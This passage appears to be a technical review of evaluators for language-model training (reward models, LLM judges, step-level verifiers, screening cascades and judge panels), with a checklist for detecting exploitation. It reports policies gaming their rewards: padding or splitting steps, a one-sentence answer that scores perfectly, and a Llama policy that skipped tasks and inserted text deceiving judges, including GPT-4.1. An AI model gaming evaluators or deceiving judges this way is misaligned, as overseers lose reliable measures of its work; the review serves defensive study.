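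*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a reward model can be accurate on average over the answers it was tested on, while optimisation moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores far too highly. More data of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard training can miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data, because the policy's answers drift away from those the reward model learned from.

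Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do no harm in training and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by how much it harms training. This weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

### How much optimisation the data can support

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation with a large reward model standing in for human annotators. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its true reward (the large model's score) first rose with the square root of the distance and later fell. The distance was the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities for its answers have changed. For best-of-N selection it is

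K = log N − (N − 1)/N

so choosing from 16 answers gives K = 1.8, and choosing from 8,192 gives K = 8.0.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons between answers. They prove that the average gain in quality cannot exceed

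σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With M = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the second term is 5.3. Optimising beyond K = 5.3, or about the best of 545 answers, cannot raise the ceiling of 3.3σ. Ten times as much data raises it only to 3.9σ.

The predicted dependence on data was tested by training scalar reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest model, the square root of log M, where M is the number of training pairs, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true gain from best-of-N selection. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. The exact curve is therefore less certain than the main result that each tenfold increase in data brings a modest further gain.

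A developer can't use the formula to decide when to stop optimising, because p is hard to measure. The formula also describes a ceiling that levels off, so it doesn't predict how far quality falls when a policy exploits a real reward model. The experiments selected and reweighted existing answers without training a policy, and the labels came from a model instead of people.

### Scalar reward models

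*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five scalar reward models for biases that a policy could exploit. Four were recent, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that scores highest among scalar models on RewardBench 2. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa.

A test for length bias paired wrong answers to grade-school maths problems with correct answers of similar length, then with padded correct answers averaging 477 words. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose it less often, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

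All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, and the models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was stated with doubt. Training on such scores could teach a policy to sound certain whether or not it is right. When the text listed several options, scores also depended on the chosen option's position in the list, even though a scalar model scores one answer at a time.

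Fein and colleagues correct these biases without retraining. For length, they average the final hidden states of padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then remove the part of each hidden state h that lies along it:

h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

With a linear output layer, this correction is the same as subtracting (p · h)(w · p) from the score, where w is the layer's weight vector. Suppose w · p is −0.4, so padding lowers the score. If p · h is 2.0 for a padded answer and 0.5 for a concise one, the correction raises their scores by 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, which removes the penalty.

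| Bias | Result of the correction |
|---|---|
| Length | Smaller gap between padded and concise answers |
| Penalty for expressing doubt | Smaller in all five models |
| Position in a list of options | Smaller in three models |
| Agreement with the user | No reduction without losing useful agreement |
| Style of particular language models | No simple linear fix |

Correcting the first three together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length correction also worked in best-of-64 selection. On maths problems, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%.

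The correction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the label a model preferred correlated with the answer's correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. At half strength, the correction left the Llama-based model almost unchanged. Developers therefore have to tune the correction for each model.

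Agreement with the user is the more worrying bias because it affects judgements of fact. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The correction could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right. Each reward model also favoured or penalised the style of particular language models, with correlations that averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

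The study did not train policies on the corrected scores, so the evidence for the correction covers only best-of-N selection. Under longer optimisation, a policy could learn to exploit a remaining bias, such as a bias towards agreement.

Another defence is to refit the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* does this with the original preference data, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write. The method beat standard PPO and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. Developers can also collect new human feedback and retrain, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation with smaller gains each round.

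### Generative judges

Some generative judges have accepted answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues brought the error rate close to zero by retraining on such cases (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). A policy can find subtler weaknesses during training, and these are harder to fix.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of human annotators. This reference judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained three policies on the smaller judges' scores and had the reference judge score the policies' answers.

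Policies trained on judges that scored without reasoning soon received near-maximum scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. This happened with every judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With a larger judge, the reference score peaked higher and declined later. Neither a penalty for moving away from the original policy nor rubrics written by the reference judge prevented the decline.

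With judges that reasoned first, the reference judge's scores kept rising too, but a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained this way got its high scores by deception. In all 100 of its outputs that the researchers read, the policy avoided the task and added text that misled the judge into approving the result. Rewriting the reference judge's prompt to target this pattern did not help.

The table compares each judge's agreement with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect, with what happened in training.

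| Judge used in training | Agreement | Reference judge's final view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low scores |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low scores |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 85.1 | Low scores |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning and scores | 85.9 | High scores, at least partly through deception |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted these outcomes. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but only one, when used for training, produced policies that the reference judge scored highly. That judge may have learned the reference judge's reasoning and, with it, a tendency to miss the same flaws.

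The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment, so shared training can't fully explain it. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's output to the baseline output 89.6% of the time, a higher score than Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained on a reasoning judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again with text that misled the judge.

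For open-ended tasks, a second language model is therefore not a safe substitute for people when a developer checks whether training has gone wrong. A run of a few hundred updates might have looked normal, because the reference judge's scores for these policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly.

### Step-level verifiers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first edited existing maths solutions and measured how the scores changed. They tested two 7-billion-parameter verifiers, taking the lowest step score as the solution's score for the Qwen team's verifier and the last step's score for a Skywork verifier. The table shows the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

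| Edit | Qwen verifier | Skywork verifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Score should stay the same** | | |
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within steps | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| **Score should fall** | | |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
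| Replace the question with another | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Rewording had little effect on either verifier's scores, but both were inconsistent at catching altered logic. The Qwen verifier cut the scores of some solutions with a false assumption to zero and barely changed those of many others, a difference the averages don't show. The paper's results for replaced questions conflict, since the text describes Skywork as the better detector but Qwen has the better averages.

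Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems from the 2024 AIME, with step scores as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork verifier, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions, and the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen verifier, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem, which contains no mathematics and therefore no wrong step.

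The accuracy is low partly because a policy this small solves almost no AIME problems to begin with, so there were few correct answers to reinforce. But a sound verifier would have kept the scores low too.

To find out how much of the Skywork policy's gain came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to unseen problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

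(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

The other 57% wasn't better reasoning either, or at least not enough to produce correct answers. In the first table, by contrast, rewording moved Skywork's scores by only 0.02. The two tests used Skywork verifiers of different sizes, but the contrast suggests that a verifier's sensitivity to style can barely affect its scores on ordinary solutions and still greatly affect its scores on solutions from a policy trained to exploit it.

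Taking the minimum step score may have protected a verifier against added text, but it did not prevent failures in policy training. When Tiwari and colleagues searched for added text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, the small Skywork verifier's average on unseen problems rose from 0.31 to 0.92, while the Qwen verifier's did not rise. They attribute the Qwen verifier's resistance to taking the minimum, since raising another step's score leaves the lowest score unchanged. However, the two models also differ in training, and each test used only eight problems. In policy training, the minimum did not protect against an answer that contained nothing to mark wrong. Cheng and colleagues' policies, which used the minimum to assign credit, also went wrong eventually when step scores were the only reward.

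#### Reward designs that a policy could not exploit

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter generative verifier that explains and labels each step before giving a final verdict. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter maths policy with four reward designs. The last column gives the average over MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems in their main comparison.

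| Reward | How the policy exploited it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | Without format checks, it added unrelated problems that it could solve | 41.1% |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | It split simple operations into many steps | Lowest of the four |
| Verdict, applied only to steps whose own label agrees with it | Without a penalty on steps, it added more and more of them | 44.0% |
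| 80% verdict, 20% step scores divided by the number of steps | Without a penalty on steps, it put the whole solution into one | 41.2% |

Under the second design, a policy can easily inflate the share of correct steps by splitting them into smaller ones. If the verifier rejects the cable answer and marks three of its four steps correct, the reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. Splitting the three correct steps into nine raises the reward to 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36, although the answer is still wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training.

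Using the verifier's final verdict as the reward was the simplest design to protect. Format checks required each solution to have a single marked answer with nothing after it, and solutions that failed got no reward. Training stayed stable with these checks in place. The verifier still judged every step before giving its verdict, so the reward reflected the reasoning, but the policy had no step count to manipulate.

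This policy averaged 47.4% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on checked answers. The AIME tests are small, but the policy was also ahead on all six benchmarks when the researchers averaged scores over 16 answers per problem. Random rewards produced no improvement. Rewarding agreement with the policy's own majority answer worked at first, but performance collapsed after 150 updates, when the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

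Where a program can check answers, step scores can play a smaller part. *VeriGate* (2026) uses them only when the answer checker gives every sampled answer the same result and the policy would otherwise learn nothing from the question. When step scores were the whole reward, they rose rapidly while correctness stayed nearly flat. With this restriction, the gap between the two stayed much smaller.

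#### Training a verifier against an adversary

A verifier can also learn from errors designed to fool it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a verifier against a second model that rewrites correct steps to make them wrong. The rewriting model gets +1 if the verifier accepts a wrong step, 0 if the verifier catches it, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The verifier gets +1 for a right judgment and −1 for a wrong one. As the verifier improves, the errors get subtler. Half of the verifier's training steps are correct originals, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the rewriting model, so that the verifier can still catch older mistakes.

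Juneja and colleagues used the verifier to guide four answering models on five maths benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest rival verifier, although a simple average of their listed accuracies gives a gain of 2.3 points. The gains were larger when they used the verifier as a reward. A 12-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached 86.8% on MATH-500, compared with 83.0% when trained with the rival and 80.0% when trained with rewards based on final answers. These accuracies were measured after training, so they don't show whether a longer run would have exploited the verifier.

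Some errors still passed, particularly when a solution applied a theorem without checking its conditions. The opponent may have been too weak to invent such errors. The method also takes more compute to train, and it decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by automatically comparing it with a reference solution. Measures used for this, such as text similarity and matching numbers, could mislabel a valid step written in an unusual way.

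### What the tests allow one to compare

These experiments don't show how scalar models, judges and step-level verifiers rank in robustness, since a design may look worse only because its test was harsher. Fein and colleagues measured biases in finished answers, the judge experiments involved training policies on open-ended tasks, and Tiwari and colleagues used a very small policy on very hard maths.

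Although they included no scalar model, the ScalePRM experiments come closest to a fair comparison because they used three generative evaluators built from the same base model to train the same policy. One evaluator gave only a verdict on the whole answer, one labelled each step first, and one also explained each label. Without format checks, the policy exploited all three. The two step-level evaluators failed within 50 to 100 updates, and the whole-answer judge failed at about update 400. With the checks, the evaluator that explained its labels produced the most accurate policy. Written reasoning therefore did not prevent the easiest exploit, but it helped once a simple rule had blocked that exploit.

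### A check before use

A developer can look for these weaknesses before committing to a full training run.

1. Collect about 200 answers from the policy, half of them correct, and score them. Note the usual gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers to the same question.

2. Make edits that should not change the score. Reword the answers, make them longer or shorter without changing the content, and have the user suggest a wrong answer. For a step-level verifier, also split one step into two. Have a person confirm a sample of the edits. A shift that is large compared with the gap from step 1 gives the policy something to exploit.

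3. Make edits that should lower the score of a correct answer. Change a number in the question, insert a false assumption, attach the answer to a different question, or delete everything after the opening sentence. Report the share of answers whose scores fall clearly, because an average can hide the ones that don't move.

4. Train a small policy on the evaluator's scores and watch its true accuracy. Use problems that the policy already solves perhaps 20 to 60% of the time, so that accuracy has room to move both ways. With 400 held-out problems, the standard error is at most 2.5 points. Measure both figures every 25 updates, and stop if the score keeps rising while accuracy stays flat or falls. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a stricter version of this test, in which an exact verifier scores every output while a 4-billion-parameter policy trains on a deliberately weakened one.

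5. If no program can check the answers, have people compare a sample with the original policy's answers, without telling them which is which. Another judge can help to find suspicious cases, but its approval isn't enough.

6. Read the highest-scoring outputs, and track their length, number of steps and similarity to one another. Then reword outputs from before and after training and score them again. If rewording costs the trained policy much more, part of its gain came from style.

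7. Keep measuring true quality during the full run, and save earlier versions of the policy. A short run can expose a weak evaluator, but it can't clear one, since the deceptive policies in the judge experiments needed hundreds of updates to develop their strategy.

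## Choosing and combining evaluators by task

Before choosing a model to evaluate answers, a developer should ask whether the task needs one. If a program can run the code, compare the numbers or check the proof, its result should come first, because a program doesn't score a wrong answer higher for being well written. The model should then judge only what the program can't check.

### What programs can and can't settle

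Programs that check answers can also miss errors. A test suite covers only the cases its writer thought of. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, but not that the formal statement matches the original question. Someone still has to check the tests or the statement, though only once per problem.

*GSAR* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a phone, compares the two kinds of reward on one 7-billion-parameter agent. The agent completed 26.7% of test tasks before training, 30.2% after training on a model's judgments and 32.8% after training on rule-based checks. The benchmark has 116 tasks, so the two trained versions differ by only three tasks. The rule-based checks were slower because they had to query the phone repeatedly.

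Simple text matching deserves less trust because it rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with their FARE evaluators in reinforcement learning, the trained model performed up to 14.1% better. StepFun reports a smaller gain in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), where model-based verifiers beat a standard program for matching maths answers by an average of 2.0% on science and engineering questions.

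A developer can also have a model extract the relevant value from an answer and a program check it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this division to train a judge, rewarding it for extracting the right value on criteria that a program can verify.

### A starting point for each task

In the table, "strong" means several separate tests agree, "moderate" means the tests are few or cover a narrow range, and "weak" means the choice rests mainly on one small test or on developers' habits.

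| Task | Evaluator to try first | Error to watch | Check to run | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking short answers with checkable results | A program; failing that, a generative judge that reasons first | Accepting a persuasive wrong answer | Acceptance rates on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers | Strong |
| Ranking open-ended answers | A generative judge in both orders, or a scalar reward model if there are many answers | Preference for length, position or a familiar style | Human-labelled pairs balanced for length | Moderate |
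| Training reward | Programs, then a reasoning judge or a scalar model from the policy's own line | Over-optimisation | A short training run with an outside measure of quality | Moderate for programs, weak for ranking the designs |
| Long reasoning chains | A generative judge to choose answers; a step-level verifier to locate errors | Rejecting chains that correct themselves | Acceptance of corrected and error-free chains | Moderate |
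| Agent transcripts | A program that checks the result, plus a judge with a rubric | Believing the agent's account of its work | Verdicts compared with what the agent actually changed | Weak |
| Safety screening at high volume | A probe or scalar screen, then a judge, then people | Bad outputs that the screen discards | Human labels on a random sample of discarded outputs | Moderate |
| Reported results | Programs or people; failing those, a judge with no part in training | Errors shared with the training evaluator | Agreement with people, separately for each system | Moderate for the risk, weak for the remedy |

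The row on reasoning chains follows Lee and colleagues' advice to score whole answers when chains are long. A small scalar verifier is a reasonable first try for locating errors with little compute. Xu and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter ActPRM with their own 8-billion-parameter generative evaluator on ProcessBench, where ActPRM scored 76.0 and theirs scored 63.5. But a smaller generative verifier from Fan and colleagues scored higher than both, so training can matter more than design.

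An agent's transcript contains tool calls, their results and the agent's account of what it did. A judge that relies on that account can be misled, as judges were when they read a candidate's reasoning. If the task was to book a meeting, a program should therefore check the calendar for the meeting. A judge can assess what the calendar doesn't show, such as whether the agent asked permission first.

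Specialised training can help evaluators judge the tool calls themselves. Xu and colleagues trained their evaluators partly on correct calls that they had altered to contain errors. On When2Call, a test of decisions about tool use, their 8-billion-parameter model was right in both answer orders 80.3% of the time, compared with 75.8% for GPT-5. This is one benchmark, and their larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one.

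*AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system that sends each transcript to rules, a rubric judge or both. If a rule fails to run, a judge scores the transcript instead. This keeps training going, but if the judge is more lenient than the rule, a policy could score higher by preventing the rule from running. Developers who copy this design should track how often the judge replaces a rule.

### A cheap screen, a judge and people

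In a cascade, an evaluator that needs little compute scores everything, and one that needs more evaluates only a selection. The following numbers are invented to show how the errors combine.

A service produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad. A scalar screen flags 1,000, including 160 of the bad ones. A generative judge then checks those 1,000. It catches 144 of the 160 bad outputs (90%) and wrongly flags 42 of the 840 good ones (5%). People receive 186 flagged outputs, of which 144 are bad. The other 56 bad outputs get through.

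| Arrangement | Outputs the judge reads | Flags for people | Bad outputs caught | Bad outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 0 | 1,000 | 160 | 40 |
| Screen, then judge | 1,000 | 186 | 144 | 56 |
| Screen, then judge with shared blind spots | 1,000 | 154 | 112 | 88 |
| Judge alone, with the same error rates | 10,000 | 670 | 180 | 20 |

The judge makes the reviewers' work manageable, but even a perfect judge couldn't recover the 40 bad outputs that the screen discarded. If those 40 are the main problem, the developer should lower the screen's cut-off and pay to run the judge on more outputs.

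In the third row, the same feature causes errors in both the screen and the judge. Suppose a polite tone lowers the screen's scores. Some polite but harmful outputs still rank among the top 1,000, but the judge then wrongly clears them. If the judge's catch rate falls to 70%, it catches 112 of the 160 harmful outputs it reviews, and the cascade misses 88 in total.

Shared blind spots matter even more when a developer relies on the judge to find what the screen missed. Suppose both evaluators check every output, and a flag from either one is enough to catch a bad output. If their errors are independent, only 4 bad outputs get through (200 × 0.2 × 0.1). If the screen also misses everything that the judge misses, 20 get through.

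Estimating how many bad outputs the screen discards takes many labels. In the example, 0.44% of the 9,000 discarded outputs are bad. A random sample of 500 would contain about two of them, and roughly one in nine such samples would contain none, so a sample of that size with no bad outputs is only weak evidence that the screen discards none.

#### Cascades in safety screening

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team put a probe in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe reads activations that the answering model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. The combined system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Flash. It sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth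 of the cost. The margins of error were wide, and the error measure gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

Probes trained on short prompts did worse on long ones. One reason is that averaging scores over all tokens can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score 0.9 and all others score 0.1, the average is 0.50 for a 200-token prompt but about 0.10 for a 100,000-token prompt. Using the highest-scoring tokens or passages instead of the whole-prompt average improved the results, but it did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the screen.

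Anthropic's cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also starts with a probe, which selects the input for a small separate classifier. The cascade used about 1% of the compute needed to run that classifier on everything, when set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. *Exstill* (2026), which summarises several developers' screening methods, describes a related system at OpenAI. A fast classifier flags conversations on sensitive biological topics, and a reasoning model decides whether the user may see the response.

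A poor first stage can ruin a cascade. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested screens for malicious web requests on a type of attack absent from their training data. The decision model Jev caught 99% of these attacks when it read all the traffic. When a simple model of character sequences chose the 20% of traffic that Jev read, the cascade caught 19%, and when a small language model chose, it caught 79%. A screen that looked for unusual requests and had trained on no attacks did much better, at 97%, but the cascade built on it caught only 29% of one group of recent attacks, which bypass a login.

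The first stage can also be too weak to reduce the second model's workload without missing many real cases. In *WebOverlay* (2026), a study of pop-ups that cover web pages, halving that workload meant missing about a third of the real pop-ups. The paper recommends running the second, stronger model on every page unless traffic is at its peak. Developers should measure this trade-off before assuming that a cascade will help.

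#### Cascades of judges

Cascades also save money in ordinary grading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes one in which Jev scores every answer and a full judge grades only those with middling scores. This cascade cut costs by 70 to 80% and lost less than 2% in accuracy. But if the first stage does little better than guessing, it may forward 90 to 100% of the answers and save almost nothing.

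A developer can also set a target for agreement with people and let each judge abstain when it can't meet the target. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) tested a cascade of three judges of increasing size on summaries. With a target of 70%, the cascade decided 93% of cases, and the smallest judge handled over half. With higher targets, more cases went to the larger judges and more were left undecided. People would have to judge the undecided cases, so a higher target means more work for them.

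Cascades rarely improve accuracy much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, replayed cascades on nine sets of human judgments, with Jev first and one of three inexpensive language models second. No cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers picked the threshold on the test data. On seven of the nine sets, however, a cascade matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost. That number fell to four when the language models read a whole rubric at once, which costs less.

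The gains were small because the judges made the same mistakes. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, the three language models gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if their errors were independent. Using each vendor's more expensive model hardly changed this.

Some of these "errors" may be disputes about the labels. On the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The judges may also have followed the written criteria while the raters followed conventions that the criteria left out. Either way, the second judge would not have corrected the first.

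### Panels and the number of independent votes

A panel of judges votes on each answer, in the hope that one judge's mistakes will be outvoted by the others. If errors tend to coincide, the panel contains less information than its size suggests. A standard formula converts n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

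Nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If they had voted independently, they would be expected to be right almost 100% of the time when they all agreed.

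The test may make panels look worse than they are in practice. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which 100 human annotators disagreed most, so the answer counted as correct was sometimes only the most popular one. Also, a developer can't know which judge is best without labelling some data. On the first task, the panel beat the average judge by about 4.5 points, so a panel is a reasonable choice when there are no labels.

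Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
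| All of these | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies shared more of their errors than the three Gemini models did. Across all pairs of frontier judges, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within Google (0.40). Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors, though it can still avoid the separate problem of a judge preferring its own answers.

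On RewardBench, the panel with the most independent votes was not the most accurate, because its weaker judges diluted the leading models' votes. On 300 safety pairs, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three-company panel 68.0%. The difference is ten pairs, which is only weak evidence for mixing strong and weak judges.

Shared errors also distort statistical tests. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled one type of question and found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, compared with 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. In 28% of the samples, only the test that wrongly treated votes as independent found a difference. Anyone who reports a panel's results should calculate the uncertainty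 over items rather than votes.

Complicated voting rules seem to offer little. The methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Hossain and colleagues built a program that uses a small labelled sample to choose a voting rule, and it chose a plain majority on all eight new factuality datasets. A developer will usually gain more by using such a sample to find the best judge and the mistakes it shares with the other judges.

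### Separate evaluators for training and final assessment

If the same evaluator supplies the training reward and the final score, any evaluator mistake that training has exploited also raises the final score. For example, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rubric reward that adds the weights of the wanted features present and the unwanted features absent, then divides the sum by the total weight.

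Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a correct diagnosis, 3 for citing evidence and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer with the right diagnosis, no real evidence and no jargon should score (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge counts the phrase "studies clearly show" as evidence, an answer containing it scores 1.0 instead. A policy can learn to add the phrase to every answer. Its reward rises by 0.3, and a final test with the same judge shows the same rise, although the answers are no better.

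*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the ways policies exploit such judges. Its experiments add known biases to judges to study how each one leads to exploitation during training. This is useful because the researchers know in advance which part of the reward is false.

The developer also has to avoid using the final evaluator for smaller decisions, such as which version of a policy to keep. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good versions and scores each on a test with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 4.7 points too high on average. The overestimate is smaller when all versions answer the same questions, but it doesn't disappear. The developer should choose the version with one evaluator and report results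 from another, on new questions.

A new judge may miss the same errors as the old one, as happened when GPT-4.1 approved the deceptive policies described in the previous section. Programs or people should therefore grade at least part of the final test. When people label a sample, the developer should measure how often the judge agrees with them as well as how well its scores correlate with theirs. A judge that marks every answer one point lower than people do has a perfect correlation but never gives the same mark. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 also passed a stricter test of agreement.

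### What developers say they use

Recent technical reports mostly follow the order suggested here, using programs as evaluators first and models for the rest. StepFun uses rule-based checks for logic, code and instruction following. NVIDIA trains on verifiable tasks first and human preferences last, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Z.ai reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that it built more than 10,000 software tasks that a program can check.

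For open-ended answers, developers have moved towards generative judges. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA chose a judge that reasons about two answers before scoring them, citing earlier research that found such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge and adjusts its scores for length. StepFun's judge compares each answer with a fixed reference, and answers with invented citations or overconfident claims get no reward.

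StepFun also checks the judge's reasoning with a second model, which reduces the judge's training reward when the judge reaches the right verdict through faulty logic. Over 200 training steps, this improved results on every benchmark by 0.5 to 3%. The gain is modest but consistent with the earlier evidence that judges need training on their reasoning.

Z.ai still combines rules, scalar reward models and generative judges. It describes rules as precise but limited, scalar models as steady and efficient but easier to exploit, and generative judges as harder to exploit but noisier. The optimisation experiments in the previous section don't establish that generative judges are harder to exploit than scalar models. The reward systems in *GLM-5* and *Step 3.5 Flash* score finished answers or tasks, which suggests that step-level verifiers are not a standard part of large training runs.

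DeepSeek has gone furthest by dropping scalar reward models and using the policy itself as the judge, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The policy is trained to judge as well as to answer, and rubrics guide its judgments. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust and says the method needs few human labels. The method also fits the finding that a reward model from the same lineage as the policy can work well in training. But the judge shares the policy's blind spots, so this arrangement particularly needs outside assessment.

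In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trains models to predict how software will respond to an agent. The reward combines a rubric judge and program checks at a ratio of nine to one, and the team credits the checks with limiting reward hacking. These reports show what works well enough for large developers, but they are weaker evidence about which design is best, because developers also choose for speed and convenience.

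### When to test again

An evaluator's measured error rate applies only to the policy, prompt mix and evaluator version used in the measurement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the policy's ability, the accuracy of the feedback and the quality of the training tasks separately, because a rise in a single score could come from any of the three.

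The routine needs two sets of human-labelled outputs. One is stored and stays the same, so any change in its scores must come from the evaluator. The other is a fresh sample, which shows how well the evaluator judges current outputs.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The policy | Label a fresh sample, and measure missed errors and false alarms again. If the score is a training reward, repeat the short training run. |
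| The prompts | Compare their length, language and subjects with those in the last test. Label extra examples of anything new, especially longer inputs. |
| The evaluator, its instructions or its reasoning mode | Run the old and new versions on the stored set, and have people read the verdicts that differ. |
| One stage of a cascade or one member of a panel | Measure shared errors again, then reset the thresholds for human review. |
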